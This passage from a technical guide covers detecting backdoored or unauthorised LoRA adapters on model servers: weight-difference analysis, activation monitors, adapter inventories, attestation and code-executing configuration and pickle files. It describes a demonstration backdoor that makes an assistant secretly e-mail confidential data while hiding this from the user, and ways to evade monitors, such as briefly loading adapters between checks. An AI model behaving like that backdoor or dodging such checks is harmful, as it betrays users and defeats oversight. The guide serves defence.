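−0.2   0.7   0.3     −0.3   0.5   0.4     −0.1  −0.2   0.1
```

W' looks normal on its own. Like W, it has rank 3. In the difference between the two, the second row is twice the first and the third row is the first with its signs reversed, so the difference has rank 1 and its singular values are 0.6, 0 and 0.

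Saving the merged weights rounds every number, so the singular values that should be zero become very small instead. The defender therefore looks for a sharp drop and counts the values before it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) uses this kind of count to compare two models fine-tuned from the same base with LoRA. The difference between their weights has a rank no higher than the sum of the two adapters' ranks. With enough such models, the method recovered every adapter's rank correctly without the base weights. A defender who has lost the base but holds several models fine-tuned from it could use the same method.

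Quantization obscures the adapter's trace much more. Rounding every entry of W' to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and then subtracting W gives a difference with singular values of about 0.61, 0.16 and 0.06. The adapter's rank-one component still stands out, but the difference has full rank.

In a large matrix, the rounding errors add up to something like random noise. If the errors in a 4096 by 4096 matrix are independent and spread evenly within one rounding step, the noise has singular values of up to about 37 steps, and parts of the adapter much weaker than that are lost in the noise. This is a rough estimate, since real rounding errors aren't quite independent and the step varies from block to block. In the simple scheme that Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, a step at 4 bits is sixteen times as large as at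 8 bits, so the noise is sixteen times as strong.

Rounding can also erase small changes. In the example, the top-left weight went from 0.5 to 0.6, and both round to 0.5. If the defender rounds W the same way as W' before subtracting, three of the nine changes disappear. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a change of less than half a step will often leave the rounded weight unchanged.

Abitante and colleagues studied how quantization can undo unlearning, which is training a model to forget something. Ordinary fine-tuning made tiny changes across all the weights, and 4-bit quantization could bring the forgotten material back. LoRA tolerates a much higher learning rate, so it made larger changes, which survived when the team merged the adapter before quantizing. This helps a defender slightly, because a merged adapter is more likely than diffuse fine-tuning to leave a visible trace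 in a 4-bit file, and a change that rounding erases completely can no longer affect the model.

### Finding the right base

The subtraction depends on choosing the right base model. Suppose the office assistant was built from a publisher's chat model, but the defender subtracts the raw model from which the publisher trained the chat model. The difference then includes all the changes from the publisher's training, which probably have full rank and hide a small adapter. The defender would see what looks like an ordinary fine-tuned model.

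A GGUF file's header can name its base model, but whoever made the file wrote that field. If the name is in doubt, other methods can infer the model's parent. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tests one that uses only simple features of the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities that models assign to text, which requires running the models. If a firm knows where it got its model, the download record is better evidence of the parent.

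The defender also has to put the tensors' entries in the same order before subtracting. According to the GGUF specification, conversion to that format can rearrange the entries of some matrices to make the model run faster. If the defender doesn't undo the rearrangement, two copies of the same weights will look unrelated.

A low-rank difference means that somebody probably merged an adapter, but it does not show whether the adapter was harmful. If the firm merged its own approved adapter, it can compute the expected difference, (α/r)BA, from the adapter file it kept and subtract that too. Only rounding errors should remain, and any further structure means that something else has changed.

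### Reading the directions of the difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in the two matrices per layer that write directly into the model's running internal state. They keep the twenty strongest output directions of each difference, which they argue correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. These steps are static analysis and need no training data or knowledge of the trigger.

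The rest of the method requires running the model. While the server processes a large sample of ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest alignment of the model's internal state with each direction. It then flags any message that takes an alignment outside its recorded range. With t directions and n clean samples, the chance of a false alarm on the next clean message is at most about 2t/n, because a new sample is equally likely to hold any rank among those seen so far. With 1,000 directions and 100,000 samples, that is 2%.

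Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, some fine-tuned with LoRA and others with full training or poisoned reinforcement learning. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to messages containing the trigger. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 67%. False positive rates were below 1% in all nine. They blame the lower detection rate on trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in normal conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

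Working out what a direction means also requires running the model. Zhong and Raghunathan put a million conversations through three popular open-weight models and had another language model summarise the ones that aligned most and least with each direction. Twenty-six of Qwen 2.5's directions concerned emoji, compared with two of Llama 3.1's. In a separate test on 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers and Llama in 6%. That is fairly good evidence that the directions track real behaviour. But if a direction responds only to a secret trigger, this method won't reveal its meaning unless a conversation in the sample contains the trigger. The firm could use the method to catch a backdoor the first time somebody sets it off, but probably not to find one in an audit of the assistant beforehand.

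The method also depends on the base weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An attacker who knows about the method can also disrupt it by shuffling the numbers in the model's internal state, which have no natural order. If the shuffle is consistent throughout the model, its answers don't change, but the subtraction compares weights that don't correspond. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the shuffling would be detectable as an enormous difference from the base model.

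## Finding which adapters a running server has loaded

The IT department can verify every file in the office assistant's package and still not know which adapters the server is applying. vLLM can hold several adapters alongside one base model and switch between them from one request to the next. According to vLLM's documentation, a program selects an adapter by putting its name in the `model` field of the request, as if the adapter were a separate model. The department therefore needs an inventory of every adapter the server will apply, with its name and origin. This inventory can't include adapters that have been merged into the base model.

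### Where to look for adapters

An inventory of loaded adapters starts with the command that launched the server. In vLLM, `--enable-lora` turns adapters on, and `--lora-modules` gives each adapter a name and a location, which can be a local folder or a Hugging Face repository. Red Hat notes that if the location is a public repository, any change there goes live without a new deployment.

Two other launch options are easy to miss. `--default-mm-loras` automatically applies an adapter to every request that contains a given type of input, such as audio, so no program has to name the adapter. `--lora-target-modules` restricts adapters to certain layers, so the same adapter file can have different effects on two servers.

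The running server also provides a list of its models at the address `/v1/models`. Requesting the list doesn't run the model, so this still counts as static analysis. For the office assistant, the list should contain two entries:

| `id` | `root` | `parent` |
|---|---|---|
| `publisher/chat-7b` | `publisher/chat-7b` | none |
| `office-mail` | `/adapters/office-mail` | `publisher/chat-7b` |

The `id` is the name that programs use, `root` is the location of the files, and `parent` is the base model. A third entry would be an adapter that nobody approved. However, the list contains no hashes, and whoever loads an adapter chooses its name. If an intruder overwrote the files in `/adapters/office-mail` and made the server reload the adapter under the same name, none of the three columns would change, so the department should also hash the files at `root`.

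A malicious plugin could make the server return a false list of models. Operators can extend vLLM with plugins that handle requests at new addresses, and according to vLLM's *Security*, nothing prevents a plugin from taking over an existing address. vLLM loads these plugins only if the operator names them in the environment variable `VLLM_PLUGINS`, a setting passed to the server when it starts, so the inventory should include this variable's value.

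A busy assistant may run as several identical servers behind one address. Each server keeps its own list of loaded adapters, so the department has to query each one directly.

An adapter folder can contain adapters that are not yet in any server's list. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* documents a plugin that runs when a request names an adapter the server hasn't loaded. The plugin searches a folder for a subfolder with that name, checks the adapter's configuration against the base model, loads the adapter and keeps it available for later requests. Anyone who can copy files into the folder can therefore add an adapter without changing the launch command. A similar plugin downloads adapters from a list of Hugging Face repositories. vLLM's documentation calls this insecure and unsuitable for production.

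Some firms can also check the software that manages their servers. AIBrix, an open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, keeps a record of each adapter it loads. According to AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, the record includes the base model, the download address, the pods that hold the adapter and the time of each loading step. If an adapter on a server's list has no such record, somebody loaded it another way.

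### Comparing an adapter's configuration with the approved one

Each adapter folder contains `adapter_config.json`, a short text file with the adapter's settings. Hashing the file is enough to detect an edit. Reading it also shows what the edit did, and it gives the department some information about an adapter that it has never recorded. Suppose the department compares the office assistant's adapter with its allow-list, the record of approved adapters and their settings, and finds the following:

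| Field | Approved value | Value on the server | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `base_model_name_or_path` | `publisher/chat-7b` | `publisher/chat-7b` | none |
| `r` (the rank) | 16 | 16 | none |
| `lora_alpha` | 32 | 64 | doubles the correction |
| `target_modules` | four matrices per layer | the same four and `down_proj` | changes 32 more matrices |
| `modules_to_save` | none | `lm_head` | replaces the model's whole output layer |

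Each field can reveal a different kind of mismatch:

- **Base model.** A different name usually means that somebody trained the adapter for another model. It can also be harmless, for example if the trainer kept the base model in a local folder and the file contains that folder's path. vLLM's folder plugin refuses an adapter whose base model doesn't match, but the name is only text, so an attacker can type the right one.
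- **Rank.** The number should agree with the shapes of the matrices in the weight file. An adapter of rank 32 would also take up 67 megabytes instead of 34. The launch option `--max-lora-rank` sets the highest rank that the server accepts. vLLM recommends matching it to the largest adapter in use, to save memory, and this has the useful side effect of blocking anything larger.
- **Scaling.** Besides `lora_alpha`, the department should check `use_rslora`, the field that switches on scaling by α/√r.
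- **Target modules.** A longer list means that the adapter changes more of the model. The weight file should contain matrices for every module on the list and no others.
- **Replaced modules.** `modules_to_save` lists any complete replacement layers, which make an adapter much larger. For a model with 4,096 columns and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a replacement output layer takes up about 262 megabytes, roughly eight times as much as the approved adapter.

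A legitimate but unrecorded retraining could explain all of the differences in the table, so the department should ask whoever maintains the adapter before it assumes an attack.

A program can make these comparisons before the server uses an adapter. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) presents such a check for an adapter that extracts booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. The base model has 28 layers and the adapter changes seven matrices in each, so the weight file must contain exactly 28 × 7 × 2 = 392 matrices, an A and a B for each one it changes. The same calculation for the office assistant gives 32 × 4 × 2 = 256. Li, Ma and Yan's program also checks names, shapes, number types, rank and scaling. It rejected all 36 altered versions they tried.

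A normal-looking configuration is weak evidence that an adapter is safe. Li and colleagues' harmless booking adapter and Red Hat's backdoored laboratory adapter both have a rank of 16 and an α of 32, and both change the same seven kinds of matrix in each layer. A defender who read only these fields could not tell them apart.

### Adapters that come and go between checks

vLLM loads adapters into a running server only if the operator has set both `--enable-lora` and the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. This run-time loading works through requests to `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, and requests to `/v1/unload_lora_adapter` remove an adapter.

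vLLM's security documentation, which calls this "not a secure operation", advises operators who need the feature to allow only trusted administrators to reach these two addresses, for example by placing a reverse proxy (a program that filters incoming requests) in front of the server. Red Hat found a blunter warning in vLLM's source code, which reserves the feature for local development. Red Hat adds that the setting often reaches production anyway, when somebody copies a configuration from a development or test system without reviewing it.

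Setting a password for the server gives only limited protection. vLLM's `--api-key` option requires the same key for ordinary chat as for loading and removing adapters, so every program that can send the office assistant a question also holds the key needed to load an adapter. Some addresses don't require the key, including `/update_weights`, which replaces the model's own weights.

Suppose the department requests the server's list every hour. An intruder loads an adapter at 9:20 and removes it at 9:25. The lists from 9:00 and 10:00 both match the approved one. If the intruder picks the time at random, an hourly check has a 5/60 chance, about 8%, of catching an adapter that is loaded for five minutes. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the checks. Checking at random times prevents that, but the chance of catching a single five-minute load is still about 8%.

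Searching the disk afterwards may not help either. The server has to read the adapter's files from somewhere, but in Red Hat's demonstration they were in a project folder outside the model's folder, and an intruder can delete them after using the adapter.

Red Hat notes that a successful request to load an adapter leaves only an ordinary log line on the server. Even that line may be missing if the server was started with AIBrix's example command, which sets the web server's log level to "warning" and so normally hides successful requests. A log kept by the reverse proxy is more reliable, because an intruder on the model server can't edit it. For the office assistant, the department could set an alert for any request to the loading address, since nobody at the firm has a reason to use it.

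### The laboratory demonstration

The adapter that Red Hat loaded and removed in this way came from an earlier experiment, which Kaplan (2026) published in June in *The Mole in the Model* for the security company Origin (originsec on GitHub). Kaplan wanted the smallest believable example of an assistant that betrays its user, and the base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has only half a billion weights. Kaplan trained the adapter on about 200 examples written by another model. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, and half showed the assistant secretly sending data away.

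Red Hat reproduced the experiment in September from Kaplan's published code, using a somewhat larger training set of 270 examples. Training took about six and a half minutes on a single consumer graphics card and produced a 35-megabyte adapter with 8.8 million weights.

The trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Names of compounds, measurements of their strength and the word "confidential" all help to set off the leak. Before e-mailing the confidential data, the model reasoned in a section that the chat window doesn't display, and its normal-looking reply didn't mention the e-mail. The adapter had learned the outside address in training, and no one had typed it. The e-mail program was a stand-in that only wrote to a file. With the adapter, the model leaked data on the two confidential prompts out of four. The base model leaked nothing on the same four, so the leaks came from the adapter.

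The run-time attack is harder in practice than in Red Hat's demonstration, where the test requests specified the backdoored adapter, `pharma-backdoor`, by name. Staff using the office assistant would still request `office-mail`, so loading a second adapter under a new name would not affect them. An intruder would have to replace `office-mail`, which vLLM's run-time loading allows, or change the name that the staff's program requests. Kaplan points out that in some setups an attacker needs only permission to write files on the machine.

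Red Hat concludes from the demonstration that inspecting an adapter's weights can't reveal this kind of backdoor, because there is no phrase to search for and comparing the model with its base is uninformative when an adapter is supposed to change it. Kaplan writes, a little more cautiously, that nobody can find triggers *reliably* by inspection. Both recommend watching what the model does, such as whether it contacts an unfamiliar address. Red Hat and Kaplan's employer sell products for this purpose, and neither source reports trying a weight-based detector on the adapter. Red Hat's conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since statistics computed from weights do identify some backdoored adapters, but it is more plausible when the trigger is as broad as a topic.

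### Checking build files, manifests and whole fleets

The setting that allows run-time loading is much easier to find than a backdoor, because it is a line of text with a known name. Red Hat proposes searching for it at three stages, using its own Kubernetes products.

1. **Before the server program is built.** A rule searches the build file, which is the recipe for the program's container image, for the variable's name. It flags the file whatever value the variable has.
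2. **Before the server starts.** A rule reads the deployment manifest, the file that tells Kubernetes what to run and with which settings. If the variable has any value, the rule reduces the number of running copies to zero.
3. **Across all of a company's clusters** (groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together). A central policy searches the stored server configurations for the variable. In one mode it only reports what it finds, and in the other it removes the variable automatically.

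These rules take little effort and would catch the copied development configuration that worries Red Hat, but they have gaps. A start-up script inside the image can set the variable without its name appearing in either the build file or the manifest. Reading the environment of the running server process would catch that case. Red Hat's start-up rule covers only parts of the cluster with a particular label. According to Red Hat, the fleet policy checks both the shared server templates and the configurations of individual models, but the example policy searches only the templates, so a company that copied it would miss a variable set for one model.

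The rules can also raise false alarms. Red Hat's checklist allows a value of 0, which turns the feature off, but its start-up rule blocks every value. A more serious problem is that some firms need the feature, because AIBrix can't manage adapters unless the variable is on. On those servers, its presence isn't a sign of tampering. These firms have to control who can reach the loading address and compare each server's list of loaded adapters with AIBrix's records.

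For firms that don't need run-time loading, Red Hat recommends naming the approved adapters in `--lora-modules` and loading them at startup. Changing an adapter then requires a restart, which is a minor inconvenience for the office assistant. Red Hat also recommends pinning each adapter by its hash, but the path in its example contains only a version number. Anyone who can write to that folder can change the files without changing the path, so the server needs a separate hash check before it starts.

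Red Hat's last measure is a network rule that allows requests only from the company's gateway and a few trusted programs. Red Hat writes that the rule also blocks a compromised helper program running next to the server, but it doesn't if the two are in the same pod, because programs in one pod share a network address and Kubernetes doesn't filter traffic between them.

vLLM isn't the only server in which adapter loading has been a weak point. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a note on 30 July 2026 about six vulnerabilities in SGLang, another open-source server. One of them was in an address that accepts an adapter's weights inside the request itself. SGLang decoded the data with pickle, a Python format that can run code as a program reads it, and filtered out known dangerous contents. The filter's list was incomplete,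 so an attacker without a password could run any command on the machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

No patch existed when CERT/CC published the note, and its attempts to coordinate with SGLang's developers had failed. CERT/CC advised operators to keep the server off untrusted networks and disable addresses they don't use. For an inventory, such a flaw is worse than an unauthorized adapter, because an attacker who can run commands on the server can also falsify its list of models and delete its logs.

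### From the checked file to the loaded weights

Attestation can narrow the gap between checking a file and loading it. Some processors can isolate part of a machine's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. The processor hashes the software that starts inside the isolated area and signs a report containing the hashes, using a key bound to the hardware (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected values.

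The report initially covers only what the machine started with, but Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can extend it to files that programs open later. IMA hashes files when they are opened and adds each hash to a log. A protected register that accepts additions but not deletions makes tampering with the log detectable. This should help detect an adapter that is loaded and removed between checks. If the logging rules cover the adapter's location, loading it creates an entry that remains after the adapter is removed. IMA can't log an adapter that arrives inside a request, as SGLang allows, because there is no file to hash.

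Li and colleagues used attestation to protect an adapter whose owner doesn't trust the cloud company running the server. Their November 2026 design uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. It works as follows:

1. The virtual machine starts from a fixed, read-only image that contains the program and the base model. The machine records hashes of the kernel, the start-up options and the image.
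2. The adapter's owner connects and receives a signed report. The report also contains a hash tied to the encryption key of that connection, so the owner knows that the report describes the machine at the other end.
3. If the hashes match the approved ones, the owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter. The client makes the same checks separately before sending any data.
4. The program reads each model file into memory and hashes those bytes. It then builds the model from the same bytes without opening the file again. It also decrypts the adapter in memory and never saves an unencrypted copy.

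The researchers tested the last step by replacing the base model's weight file just after the program had checked it. In a common alternative to their method, the program checks a file and then gives the inference library the file's path. The library opened the path again and loaded the replacement, which changed all 180 outputs. With the researchers' method, which gives the library the bytes the program has already checked, all 180 outputs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the file before the check, the check detected the replacement every time.

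Read-only storage is an alternative to passing bytes directly. On a read-only image, where the service had no permission to change any file, both methods produced identical outputs. This is probably easier for the office assistant, because the firm can put the base model and the adapter on a read-only volume, check them there and let vLLM load them by path.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the adapter had any effect once loaded. They ran the same 48 requests with the adapter on, with it off and with its scaling set to zero. The last two settings gave identical outputs, and turning the adapter on changed every one. Unlike a hash, this behavioural test can detect a server that loads the correct adapter but fails to apply it.

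The service took 0.94% longer per request than the same model running directly in the same protected machine. That figure excludes the overhead of the protected machine itself, because both versions ran inside it. The test was also small, with one fixed adapter and a base model of 0.6 billion weights on an ordinary processor. The cloud provider's TDX platform was out of date, so a strict policy rejected every report. The team had to allow that status, and a firm that did the same would be accepting a machine without the latest security updates.

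Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs). In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs point out that a server usually checks the weights on its main processor and then copies them to the GPU, and that an attacker could change them in between. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself, as Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry does. On the hardware available in 2025, their method offered faster hashing but not attestation, which depended on a planned extension of TDX to GPUs. They also note that when a model uses an adapter, the verifier has to check the base model, the adapter and that the two belong together. They found that existing attestation systems could not do this efficiently for models assembled while the server runs.

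Attestation has the same limit as signing, since a hash doesn't show what an adapter does. Imamura proposes also running an audit inside a protected environment, which hashes the item, runs a published audit program on it and signs the hash together with the result. A supplier could use this to prove that a particular scanner had passed an adapter without revealing the adapter. Imamura demonstrates the method on a much simpler case, an automated security check of a Python script, but it could also apply to weights. The signed result is only as good as the scanner. A supplier could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the firm should decide in advance which audit it requires.

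### Changes in memory after loading

An attacker may also alter the weights after the server has loaded them correctly. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for phones and other devices that come with a built-in model. The manufacturer adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer produces a secret pattern, called a watermark, in response to secret inputs. While the model runs, a protected part of the processor periodically copies a few randomly chosen layers and checks their watermarks. If a check fails, the device stops the model.

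Each round checks only a few layers, so it can miss the ones an attacker has changed. In the team's example, an attacker has changed four of a model's 36 layers. Each round checks four random layers and has a 61% chance of missing all the changed ones. With one round every 100 tokens, a 1,000-token conversation includes ten rounds, and the chance that all ten miss is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%. Concentrating the change in fewer layers makes it harder to detect. If the attacker changes only one layer, each round has a 32/36 chance of missing it, and all ten rounds miss it 31% of the time.

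A separate adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so the watermark in those weights might still be intact. Zhang and colleagues therefore also monitor the memory of the model's program and block the program if anything there changes. They list added adapters among the attacks this should stop, but their replacement tests altered existing layers instead. The whole system made the model 8% to 9% slower and used about 7% more energy. It also assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover an intruder with full control of the office assistant's server.

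*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks in the hardware that runs the model. It assumes that an attacker can change anything in the memory outside the chip. A trusted program hides short check codes in the lowest bits of the quantized weights, and a circuit on the chip verifies the codes each time it reads the weights. The chip starts calculating after a quick check but releases no results until the full check passes. The design also protects the model's temporary data, such as its record of the conversation so far.

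The check codes reduced accuracy only slightly, raising perplexity by less than 0.4% on average in the 4-bit models the team tested. Reading the weights of a model with half a billion parameters took 0.41% longer than with no protection, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design that stores its check codes separately, but the checking circuit is about 28% larger. Qi and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious models that somebody has authorized. They tested the circuit in simulation, so firms can't buy it yet.

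A simpler measure on an ordinary GPU server is for the IT department to restart the office assistant regularly from verified, read-only files, with run-time loading turned off. A restart clears any adapter or altered weights that exist only in memory, but it doesn't reveal that they were there.

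## Configuration fields and file formats that run code or redirect loading

Restarting the office assistant from approved files only helps if those files are safe to load. Some entries in a model's configuration make the loading program import Python code or fetch files from elsewhere, and weight files in some formats can run code when loaded. An attacker who gets code to run this way controls the machine as well as the model's answers, often before the server handles its first request.

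### Configuration entries that do more than describe the model

Besides the model's type and dimensions, `config.json` can contain entries that direct the loading program to something else:

- **`auto_map`** ties a role, such as interpreting the configuration, to a Python class. The class is usually in a file in the same repository. If the value starts with another repository's name and a double hyphen, Hugging Face's Transformers library fetches the code from there instead. Publishers of new model designs often need this field, so its presence isn't a sign of tampering.
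- **`_name_or_path`** holds the name of a repository or folder. Often it is left over from training and has no effect. But Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, warn that some programs fetch files from this location, so changing the value can lead a user to an attacker's repository.
- **File paths** can make a program read or write files outside the model's folder.
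- **Web addresses**, which appear mainly in older configuration files, can make a program download a file. Even a visit to the address reveals the user's IP address.

Suppose someone has altered the office assistant's configuration:

| Approved file | Altered file | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| `"hidden_size": 4096` | `"hidden_size": 4096` | none |
| `"_name_or_path": "publisher/chat-7b"` | `"_name_or_path": "chat-mirror/chat-7b"` | a repository that isn't the publisher's |
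| no entry | `"auto_map": {"AutoConfig": "chat-mirror/extras--config.ChatConfig"}` | Python code in another repository |
| no entry | `"index_file": "/srv/shared/index.pkl"` | a path outside the model folder, to a file type that can run code |

The firm can find all three changes by comparing the files with its approved copy. A defender without an approved copy has to judge each entry separately. The `auto_map` entry is the most worrying because it points to code in another repository, which hashing the model's own repository doesn't cover. Unless the firm also pins the version of that other repository, its owner can change the code without altering any approved file.

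### ConfigScan

Ding and colleagues built ConfigScan to find harmful entries in configuration files on Hugging Face. The tool works in three stages:

1. **Rules.** The tool searches the names of entries for words such as "url" and "file", and their values for "http", "root" or a path that starts with a slash. It also checks whether `_name_or_path` matches the repository's own name.
2. **README summary.** A language model reads the repository's instructions and answers three questions: what the project is for, whether the sample code makes unknown network connections, and whether it opens local files. If there is no README, the model guesses from the repository's name which library the project uses.
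3. **Judgement.** One language model lists possible vulnerabilities and sketches how an attacker could use each one. Another scores its confidence in these findings and comments on them. The two then go over each vulnerability separately, in several rounds. If the score stops rising, the tool keeps the highest one.

ConfigScan needs the later stages because the danger often depends on the program that reads the configuration. Ding and colleagues give the example of a Transformers module that loads pickle files, which can run code. The module is an official part of the library, but a malicious configuration can direct it to an attacker's file.

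The team ran the rules on 150,000 repositories and flagged 13,091 for file paths, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for repository names, together up to a third of the total. They then ran the full tool, ConfigScan, on 1,000 of the flagged repositories. It reported two, both of which referred to unknown repositories, and cleared the other 998. The team checked all 1,000 results by hand and agreed with every verdict.

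The rules were therefore wrong about 99.8% of the sample. The full tool raised no false alarms on the 998 clean repositories, so its false positive rate on files like these is probably below 0.3%. Its miss rate is much less certain. The sample contained only two malicious repositories, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. They may also be copies of one demonstration, since both are called RagRetriever and one belongs to an account named HuggingWorm. Every repository in the sample had already triggered a rule, so the test can't measure how many harmful configurations the rules overlooked.

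High false positive rates matter less to a firm that runs only a few models. For the office assistant, the rules alone would produce a handful of lines for someone to read.

### When turning off remote code doesn't work

The main protection against `auto_map` is to leave `trust_remote_code` off, which stops the loading program from importing code from the repository. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) notes that users trust such defaults, platforms trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors depend on the platforms to isolate and verify code.

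vLLM has had three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on the server even though the operator had turned remote code off. Each has a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known security flaw.

- **CVE-2025-66448.** One of vLLM's configuration classes, for a Nemotron model that handles images, followed an `auto_map` entry without checking the setting. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* describes an attack with two repositories, in which the victim loads a harmless-looking one whose configuration points to malicious code in the other.
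- **CVE-2026-22807.** While working out which code a model needed, vLLM went through the `auto_map` entries and imported the code they named, whatever the setting. According to OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026), this happened at startup. The attacker needed influence over the model's folder or repository, but no access to the running server. (RCE stands for remote code execution.)
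- **CVE-2026-27893.** vLLM's own files for two model families, Nemotron-VL and Kimi-K2.5, turned the setting on when they loaded parts of the model. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (2026) explains that these lines survived both earlier fixes because they were in a different part of the program. Rapid7, a security company, describes the flaw as an incomplete fix of the other two.

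A defender can find out which of these flaws a server has by reading the version number of the installed program:

| vLLM version | Flaws present |
|---|---|
| up to 0.10.0 | CVE-2025-66448 |
| 0.10.1 to 0.11.0 | all three |
| 0.11.1 to 0.13.0 | CVE-2026-22807 and CVE-2026-27893 |
| 0.14.0 to 0.17.1 | CVE-2026-27893 |
| 0.18.0 and later | none of the three |

By October 2026 vLLM had reached version 0.25.0, which fixed an unrelated flaw that let attackers exhaust the server's memory (Ferris, 2026, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*).

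A version check works only after somebody has published the flaw. On 20 January 2026, the day before OSV's entry on CVE-2026-22807 appeared, a server with version 0.13.0 would have looked up to date. Checking the package for an `auto_map` entry or a Python file would have given an earlier warning, because either one means that the package contains or points to code that a faulty loader might run. The office assistant's approved package has neither, so a loader with these flaws would have had no code to run.

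Searching for known field names isn't enough, though. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw in Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x that let an attacker put a malicious payload in the configuration file. On machines that also had a package called "kernels", loading the model ran the payload even with remote code disabled. Users downloaded those versions an estimated 232 million times in six months, although far fewer machines must have been vulnerable. Comparing the whole file with an approved copy would reveal such an entry, whatever its name.

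A check for custom code can also run too early. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, downloaded models in two requests and looked for custom code only after the first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, someone who changed the repository between the two requests, a window of about 0.3 seconds, could get code past the check. Because of a related flaw, Diffusers didn't check models loaded from the user's own disk. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports that the maintainers advised users who couldn't upgrade immediately to load models, including local copies, only from trusted, audited sources.

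CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 can save a Python file from a repository before asking the user for permission. The library still won't run the file without permission, so an investigator who finds such a file in its cache folder needs other evidence that the server ran it.

Settings with reassuring names can also make people less careful. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When code for loading a model with Keras, a machine-learning library, included `safe_mode=True`, average comfort with running it rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Yet the team had found that Keras silently ignored this setting for files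 in its older format. Keras has since fixed the problem, but Google's security team told the researchers that it doesn't consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary.

### Code inside weight files

PyTorch's older weight files use pickle, which stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import a function or object, those that call a function, and those that alter an existing object. An ordinary file might restore a weight matrix by importing a PyTorch function that assembles matrices and calling it with the right numbers. A malicious file can use the same kinds of instruction to import a function that runs system commands and call it with the attacker's command. Python follows the instructions as it reads them, so the command runs before the program has a model to inspect.

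A safetensors file has no such instructions. It starts with the length of a header, which lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights. The weights follow as plain numbers, which a program reading the file can only copy into memory. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out the drawback that safetensors can't store the model's architecture. The code that does the calculations has to come from either the server program or a repository named in `auto_map`.

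Text-based formats can also be unsafe. Keras files describe a model's layers in JSON, the format `config.json` uses, and Keras used to turn names in that JSON into functions without enough checks. Digregorio and colleagues built a file that presented a command-running function as a layer. Google's security team told them that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

Pickle has become less common but is still in use. In March 2024, Casey and colleagues examined 4,023 of the most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and found that 59% of the model files used formats they considered unsafe, which include ONNX and NumPy as well as pickle. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of files and covers several formats, while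 the second is a share of repositories and covers only pickle.

If a firm must load a pickle file, it can restrict what the file may import. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting allows only weights and simple data types. The research tool PickleBall builds a list of permitted functions for each machine-learning library. In one test, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 51 of 252 clean ones.

### How file scanners decide what to flag

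Scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and list the functions that the file would import. Different scanners judge this list in different ways:

- **ModelScan**, from the security company Protect AI, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. It can miss a harmful function that nobody has added to the list.
- **Fickling**, from the security company Trail of Bits, flags everything outside a short list of permitted functions. The default list contains only a few basic Python functions, so Fickling also flags ordinary files that use PyTorch.
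- **PickleScan**, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, combines a list of dangerous functions with a list of permitted ones.
- **ModelAudit** also relies on a list of dangerous functions, and adds patterns for known vulnerabilities.

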